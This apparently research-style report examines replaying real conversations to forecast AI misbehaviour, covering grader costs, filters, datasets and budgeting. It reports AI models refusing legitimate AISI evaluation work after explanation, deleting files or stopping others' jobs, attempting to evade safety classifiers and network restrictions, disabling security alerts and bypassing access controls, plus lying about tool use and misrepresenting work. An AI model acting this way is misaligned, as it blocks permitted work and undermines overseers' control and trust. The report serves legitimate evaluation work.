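OpenAI also ran the test under better conditions than an outsider would have. It generated the WildChat replies with the same safety systems as the live product and graded them with its own graders. An outsider using the model through an API may not get ChatGPT's system prompt or safeguards, and usually can't see the model's reasoning. The outsider's errors would probably be larger, and the outsider couldn't measure them without live traffic.

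### Ranking models from different developers

Researchers can use public prompts to compare models from competing companies, which can't share their users' conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers. They used GPT-5.4 to flag replies containing anything misaligned, and ranked the models by how often their replies were flagged. They left what counted as misaligned to the grader, with no list of categories, because developers set different limits on what a model may say.

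They then compared this ranking with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for acting out adversarial scenarios. Eleven models appeared in both, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.973, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

The Petri scores came from a chart of alignment over time that Jan Leike published in January 2026. Some of its points had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to infer which models they showed. If newer models generally do better on both tests, ranking the models by release date might match the Petri scores well too. Checking this would show how much the 10,000 replies add beyond release date.

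Replacing the judge with o3 reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.971. But Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both judges, as OpenAI models, could share a preference for replies that follow OpenAI's policies.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test for a related bias. Anthropic told Claude models that either Claude or another company's model had written a transcript, then asked them to rate the behaviour in it. Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's, while Claude Opus 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This is only partly reassuring for the WildChat ranking. The judge there didn't know which model had written each reply, so any favouritism would have to come from the replies themselves, and Anthropic tested only the effect of the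 label. An evaluator could check for such favouritism by using judges from several developers.

### Two explanations for the agreement with Petri

Anthropic designed Petri to provoke serious misconduct, such as deception and attempts to escape oversight. Sheahan and Carroll were surprised that everyday chats gave almost the same ranking as Petri, and they are unsure why.

Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave safely that carries over to dangerous situations. In that case, an evaluator with a small budget could rank a dozen models by replay and then run targeted scenarios only on the few it might use. A good result in replay would also be some evidence that a model behaves safely in dangerous situations the evaluator hadn't tested.

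Alternatively, ordinary failures may largely determine Petri's overall scores. A model can lose points for hallucinating, refusing badly or complying too readily, and these failures are much more common than sabotage. The agreement would then show only that both methods measure general quality. A model could rank first on both and still sabotage research in rare circumstances, so an evaluator worried about sabotage would have to build sabotage scenarios and examine those results separately.

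Under either explanation, Petri's overall score adds little to the ranking that replay already provides. The better reason to run targeted scenarios is that they give separate results for particular severe behaviours.

Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for serious misconduct alone. If the close match disappeared, that would favour the second explanation. Until someone does this, the second is safer to assume, because an evaluator who wrongly assumes it will pay for some unnecessary tests, while one who wrongly assumes the first could approve a dangerous model.

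### An organisation's own records

An organisation that already uses AI has a record of the work it cares about, often including tool calls. Souly and colleagues used real transcripts from such records to check their imitation of Claude Code. They reconstructed AISI staff members' sessions from logged API requests and used a language model to summarise the task in each session so that they could run it again.

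This differs from replay because the tested model started from a summary instead of the original conversation. Souly and colleagues did not use the sessions to forecast misbehaviour rates. All the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so differences in style could have affected other models' answers when they compared those sessions with their own simulated runs.

An organisation's records can contain requests that would rarely appear in a public chat collection. Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help AISI staff with their research. In one case, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models under evaluation would say they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 agreed after the researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, but a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation. A company could learn about similar problems before switching models by replaying its staff's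 recent requests.

A company could also follow OpenAI's whole procedure, recording forecasts before the switch and checking them against its own use afterwards. The main obstacle is sample size. If a company replays 5,000 conversations and finds no failures of a given kind, it can rule out only rates above 60 per 100,000. GPT-5.4's real rate was below that in 14 of OpenAI's 20 categories.

### Public records of coding agents

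Newer public collections contain the tool use that WildChat lacks. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) presents almost 18,000 sessions from developers who installed a tool that logs their coding agents. The collection is still growing, so an evaluator can choose recent sessions, and each log is linked to a saved version of the code.

The collection is large enough to compare models only if they differ a lot. If serious misbehaviour were as common as in OpenAI's replay of its employees' Codex tasks, replaying one turn from each session would produce about 24 flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which is barely enough to tell the two apart.

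SWE-chat probably also leaves out many failures, because a developer who abandons a session may never save its log. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and would have scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by collecting sessions, including failed ones, that GitHub already displays on public repositories. The dataset has 635,886 sessions from May 2025 to September 2026, with about 28 million tool calls and their results, which could supply the examples that a tool simulator needs. However, GitHub's own Copilot agent accounts for nearly all the sessions. Restoring an agent's starting point would also take work, because the dataset doesn't include commits, and comment threads and other context are often hard to recover.

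A third source is exported chat histories. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 14,789 sessions of this kind with 5,785 from SWE-chat.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) uses public sessions to replay whole tasks with new agents. The user's recorded messages may not fit a different agent's work, so a simulator infers from the recording what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request. It then writes new messages in response to what the new agent does.

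One test of the simulated users compared an agent told to avoid the actions that the real user had objected to with an agent told to repeat them. The first agent scored better in 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half, which suggests that the simulated users reacted to the agents' behaviour. But in about half of the replays, the simulated user asked for extra work that the real user had never requested.

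Kim and colleagues also had 16 developers read replays of their own sessions with three different agents. Fourteen changed their ranking of the agents, and ten changed their first choice. This shows that replay can influence a decision, though not that the new choices were better. The scores measured task success and the user's effort, so a developer worried about misbehaviour would need to add graders for it.

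None of these papers compares rates of misbehaviour in public sessions with rates in a developer's private traffic. An evaluator can use the sessions to find failures and compare models, but has little basis for treating the results as forecasts. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers check public collections against their private data, as OpenAI did with WildChat. A developer could publish the results of that check without releasing private conversations.

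### Replay at other developers

Anthropic has used a form of replay, but with conversations selected for bad behaviour. *Claude Code*, an online summary of parts of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a test based on real sessions in which a model had acted destructively, for example by deleting files or stopping other people's jobs without permission. Anthropic cut off each session just before the destructive action and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 continue from there. Mythos Preview acted destructively in roughly 15% to 25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40% to 48%.

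When sessions in which Opus 4.6 had acted destructively were replayed, the model acted destructively again less than half the time, which shows how much chance affects a single replay. As with Challenging Prompts, the results don't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary work.

Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5's behavior while its own staff used the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The card's table of contents lists no replay of ordinary traffic. Monitoring a pilot avoids the errors of a simulated environment, but the model can do real harm during the pilot.

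## Comparing costs and dividing a testing budget

OpenAI claims that replay takes less manual work than custom test sets, but neither its post nor the paper by Williams and colleagues gives a figure in money, staff hours or computing time for either method. A simple cost model can still show when replay would be cheaper, and providers' list prices give a reasonable estimate of the computing cost.

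### When replay becomes cheaper

Over R releases, replay costs:

F + R(m + r)

Written test sets for K categories of misbehaviour cost:

K(w + Ru)

| Symbol | What it pays for | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| F | Building the replay pipeline | $1,000,000 |
| m | Repairs, updates and human review, per release | $50,000 |
| r | Generating, auditing and grading replies, per release | $70,000 |
| w | Writing the test set for one category | $40,000 |
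| u | Refreshing that set, per release | $15,000 |

All five costs are assumptions chosen for illustration. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, F covers four years of work, m about ten weeks, w eight weeks and u three weeks. A set that PhD scientists must write, such as TroubleshootingBench, could cost far more than $40,000. The cost of running a written set is small enough to leave out of the cost model.

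With 20 categories, replay costs $1.12 million for the first release and written sets cost $1.10 million. By the second release the totals are $1.24 million and $1.40 million, so replay is already cheaper. The general formula for the break-even point is:

R = (F − Kw) / (Ku − m − r)

With five categories, replay never breaks even, because maintaining and running the pipeline costs $120,000 per release, while refreshing five written sets costs $75,000. On these figures, replay needs at least nine categories to break even, and with ten it takes 20 releases.

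OpenAI calls the infrastructure a one-time cost, so upkeep is the most interesting assumption to vary. The table changes only m and keeps the number of categories at 20.

| Upkeep per release | Releases until replay breaks even |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1.1 |
| $100,000 | 1.5 |
| $150,000 | 2.5 |
| $200,000 | 6.7 |
| $230,000 or more | Never |

Replay can therefore still be worthwhile with a good deal of upkeep, but not if it needs a full-time engineer for every release. A chat product with few tools might stay near the top of the table, while an agent that works through many outside services could easily end up near the bottom because its tool simulator needs more upkeep.

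A developer can spread the construction cost over several products. For example, OpenAI forecast GPT-5.6's behaviour from both ChatGPT conversations and internal traffic, and the two forecasts presumably share some software. Written sets also need upkeep that is easy to overlook. When GPT-5.2 failed some items in a test of images related to self-harm, OpenAI examined the failures by hand and found that faulty grading had produced false positives. Developers have to repeat this check for every set that gives a surprising score.

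### The price of grading

Suppose a conversation and the new reply total 4,500 tokens. If 20 graders each read both, together they process 90,000 tokens per conversation, or 18 billion tokens for 200,000 conversations.

Graders also write tokens, and because Williams and colleagues ran theirs at high reasoning effort, each one may produce a long chain of reasoning before its verdict. The table assumes 1,000 written tokens per verdict, or 4 billion in total. GPT-6.2 prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, and Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*. The price for GPT-5, which belongs to the same family as the study's graders, comes from an older OpenAI list, *Pricing*. Google lists Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written.

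| Grader model | Reading 18 billion tokens | Writing 4 billion tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $1,800 | $2,000 | $3,800 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $5,400 | $10,000 | $15,400 |
| GPT-5 | $22,500 | $40,000 | $62,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $36,000 | $40,000 | $76,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $72,000 | $80,000 | $152,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $144,000 | $160,000 | $304,000 |

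The most expensive graders cost 80 times as much as the cheapest. With GPT-5 as the grader, output costs more than input once a verdict takes more than about 560 tokens, so the length of the grader's reasoning affects the cost as much as the length of the conversation.

These totals leave out the graders' instructions and the candidate model's own reasoning, which the misalignment graders also read. If the candidate produces 1,500 tokens of reasoning and nine graders read them, the number of tokens read rises by 15%.

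Generating the replies is cheap by comparison. If the prefix has 4,000 tokens and the candidate writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and reply, 200,000 replies cost about $5,600 at GPT-6.2 Sol's price. An auditor that reads every reply once costs about as much as one more grader. With GPT-5 as grader and auditor, the whole run costs about $71,000, close to the $70,000 in the cost model.

That sum covers only the forecast. Grading 700,000 live conversations after release, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4, would cost about $219,000 more at the same prices. If the developer counted this as a cost of replay, replay would never break even at 20 categories. Checking 200,000 live conversations instead would cost $62,500 and move the break-even point to 1.7 releases. Many developers will want to know their live rates anyway, and for them this grading isn't an added cost of replay.

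The cost also grows in proportion to the sample. Measuring the rate of a failure that occurs once in 200,000 conversations to within 30% takes about 2.2 million conversations, which would cost roughly $780,000. OpenAI is right that developers can buy better coverage with compute instead of labour, but for rare failures the compute soon costs more than a hand-built test set.

List prices are a good guide to costs for a company that buys access to someone else's model. A developer that owns its models pays for hardware and electricity instead, so its real costs may be much lower.

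### Discounts that leave the graders alone

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a 50% discount on batch jobs, which return results later. Replayed conversations rarely have to be graded immediately, so a developer can usually use batch jobs and cut the GPT-5 grading bill to about $31,000.

Because all 20 graders read the same conversation, the provider can store it after the first read and charge less for the other 19. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal price to store text for five minutes and 0.05 times the normal price for each later read. Twenty reads then cost as much as 2.2 ordinary ones, so the reading bill falls from $36,000 to about $4,000, while the writing bill stays at $40,000.

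For this to work, the conversation has to come before each grader's instructions. A developer whose graders use the opposite order should check that switching it doesn't change the graders' verdicts. The first request also has to finish storing the conversation before the others begin, which may be hard to arrange in a batch job.

### One combined grader

Asking one grader for all 20 verdicts at once saves more money. The grader reads each conversation only once, so input falls from 18 billion tokens to 0.9 billion. If it writes 3,000 tokens per conversation to give all 20 verdicts, the GPT-5 bill falls from $62,500 to about $7,100.

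Williams and colleagues don't report trying a combined grader, so its accuracy is an open question. A grader with 20 definitions to apply may catch obvious problems but miss subtle ones, such as a reply that slightly misstates a tool result. A single error may also affect several categories. If the grader reads a villain's speech in a short story as the model's own opinion, it could flag the reply for hate, harassment and extremism.

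A combined grader is also harder to maintain. If a developer rewrites the definition of harassment, the new wording could shift the other 19 verdicts, so the developer has to check all of them before comparing the new model with the old one. With separate graders, the developer only has to revalidate the harassment grader.

A compromise is to use two graders, one for the 11 content categories and one for the nine that mostly concern dishonesty. Only the second needs to read the model's reasoning. The developer should test any grouping on confirmed failures, since a random sample would contain too few of the rare ones.

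### A cheap filter first

A developer can also run the graders on fewer conversations instead of merging them. A cheap model first screens every reply and passes any that might be a problem to the graders. With a filter based on Claude Haiku 5.5, reading 200,000 conversations costs about $90, and writing 100 tokens on each costs another $10.

If the filter passes 5% of replies, running the 20 GPT-5 graders on them costs about $3,100. The 5% figure should be generous, because GPT-5.4's measured rates for all 20 categories add up to about 1.4% of replies, and some replies probably fall into more than one category.

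Failures that the filter misses never reach the expensive graders. If the filter and the graders each catch 90% of failures independently, together they catch 81%. This loss would matter little for comparing models if it were constant, but the filter may work better on one model than another. Suppose it catches 90% of the old model's failures but only 60% of the new model's, because the new model misleads people more subtly. The measured failure rate will then fall by a third even though the two models misbehave equally often.

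The developer should therefore also send a random sample of the rejected replies to the full graders. Checking 10,000 would cost an extra $3,100. This would show if the filter was missing many cases of a common misbehaviour, but finding no failures would rule out only a missed-failure rate above 30 per 100,000. GPT-5.4's measured failure rate was below that in half of OpenAI's 20 categories. Mixing known failures into the ordinary replies is a better test of whether the filter catches rare ones.

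With the filter, the random check and an auditor that still reads everything, the run costs about $15,000 instead of $71,000. The developer could save the difference or replay nearly five times as many conversations. But a larger sample is most useful for finding rare failures, and the filter is hardest to validate on those. A developer that has already spent $1 million on a pipeline may decide that saving $56,000 per release doesn't justify the errors a filter could introduce.

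### Choosing a method for each risk

Some risks need a written set whatever replay shows, but the cost model assumes that replay replaces every written set. If replay can replace only 12 of the 20 sets, the developer still has to pay for the other eight, and the break-even point moves from about one release to nearly nine. K should therefore count only the sets that the developer could safely stop maintaining.

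Replay can also help a developer decide which sets to write. OpenAI has used its results to find blind spots in its traditional tests. Five questions help to decide how to divide the money for a particular risk:

1. How often is the failure likely to occur? Multiply the expected rate by the number of conversations the budget allows. If the result is below about 10, replay will give only a rough rate. If it is below three, even a clean sample is weak evidence of safety.
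2. How severe is one case? If a single case would be unacceptable, pay for an adversarial search regardless of the expected rate.
3. Do past conversations contain the context in which the failure would occur? If not, someone has to create it.
4. Does a valid grader exist? If not, pay for one before paying for a large sample. An audit can look for the failure in the meantime but can't measure its rate.
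5. Can the developer rebuild the state of the tools? If it can do so for only some tasks, replay those and build test environments for the others.

The table applies these questions to four risks. The frequencies for overstated certainty and agents come from measurements of GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, and the frequency for catastrophic misuse is an assumption.

| | Overstated certainty | Rare catastrophic misuse | Failure tied to a new tool | Agent exceeding its permissions |
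|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About 250 per 100,000 replies | 1 in 10 million conversations | Unknown | At most about 60 serious flags per 100,000 tasks |
| Severity of one case | Usually low | Extreme | Depends on the tool | Moderate to high |
| Context in past conversations | Yes | Almost never | Mostly missing | Yes, for existing tools |
| Valid grader | Yes, with access to the model's reasoning | Only for known kinds of request | Probably not yet | Yes, though it misses some cases |
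| Tool state | Rarely matters | Rarely matters in chat | No past examples | Partly recoverable |
| Where to spend | Replay | Adversarial tests | Written scenarios, then a pilot | Both methods |

#### Overstated certainty

OpenAI's closest category is "conceals uncertainty", which covers replies that present uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete. It suits replay well because almost any factual question gives a model a chance to do this, and 200,000 conversations contain hundreds of cases.

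The published replay forecast for GPT-5.4 was 339.0 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 246.8. A developer who assumed no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 244.0 would have been off by only 2.8. The forecast used nearly 700 flagged replies, far too many for chance to explain replay's error. Replay is still the better use of the budget, because a developer who reuses the earlier model's rate can never foresee a change, but the money should go into finding the source of the error.

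The developer can use a smaller sample for categories where failures are more common. OpenAI measured rates above 200 per 100,000 in four categories: concealed uncertainty, fabricated facts, lying about tools and misrepresented work. A sample of 40,000 conversations would contain about 80 or more cases of each, enough to detect a 1.5x change between two models. Running those four graders on 40,000 conversations instead of 200,000 would cut the GPT-5 grading bill by $10,000 without changing any grader.

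#### Rare catastrophic misuse

Suppose a model would give someone crucial help with a biological weapon once in ten million conversations. A replay of 200,000 conversations has a 2% chance of including such a case. The 30 million conversations needed for a 95% chance would cost about $10.7 million at the prices above. Even that sample might miss these cases, because someone planning an attack has good reason to use a Temporary Chat or refuse permission for data use, and OpenAI's sample excludes both.

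A developer should spend this part of the budget on experts, written tests and automated adversarial searches. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-6.2 models has separate sections on biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, and on threat modelling, or working out how an attacker might use a model. OpenAI notes that deliberately provoking a failure also lets it check whether its other safeguards would detect and contain the failure. A developer doesn't need to forecast the rate to decide that a model which gives this help should not be released without stronger safeguards.

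#### A failure tied to a new tool

A developer giving a chatbot its first purchasing tool would want to know whether the model will buy the wrong item, spend too much or pay without asking. Old conversations would contain no such purchases, and the tool simulator would have no examples of declined cards or out-of-stock items. Williams and colleagues warn that even a sample weighted towards risky conversations may miss failures that depend on a model's new abilities.

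Most of the money should go into written scenarios that use a simulated shop. The developer can then run a small pilot with a low spending limit on the tool and a person confirming each payment. If none of 3,000 attempted purchases is unauthorised, the pilot rules out rates above about 1 in 1,000. That is modest reassurance for a popular product, but the pilot also supplies real conversations and tool responses for the next replay.

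Replay has one inexpensive use before the pilot. The developer can add the purchase tool to old conversations and count how often the model tries to use it when nobody has asked it to buy anything. For example, the model might try to sign a user up for a phone contract when the user only wanted to compare two. The attempt counts as a failure, so the run can stop there and the simulator doesn't have to imitate the shop.

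#### An agent exceeding its permissions

OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too. A test author might never think of that misunderstanding, which is a good reason to replay real tasks. But the failure also depends on which systems the agent can access, and a simulator may not reproduce the alert system or its permissions.

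Here the developer needs both methods. It can replay coding tasks whose files it has saved, and write tests for actions that depend on outside services, such as changing cloud permissions or using a colleague's password. OpenAI used both methods for GPT-6 Astra, reporting a new set of alignment tests alongside its simulation of internal work. The written tests should include requests that the tools reject, like the one that led Astra to bypass a test workspace's access controls.

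Computing costs deserve more attention for agents than for chat. If each replayed task involves 50 tool calls, and the candidate and the simulator each reread 40,000 tokens at every call, together they read 4 million tokens per task. For 54,000 tasks, about the number in the Astra replay, that would cost $432,000 at GPT-6.2 Sol's ordinary input price, but only about $22,000 if nearly all the text were read from cache at the reduced rate. A developer should therefore measure the actual cost per task on a few hundred tasks before deciding how many to replay.
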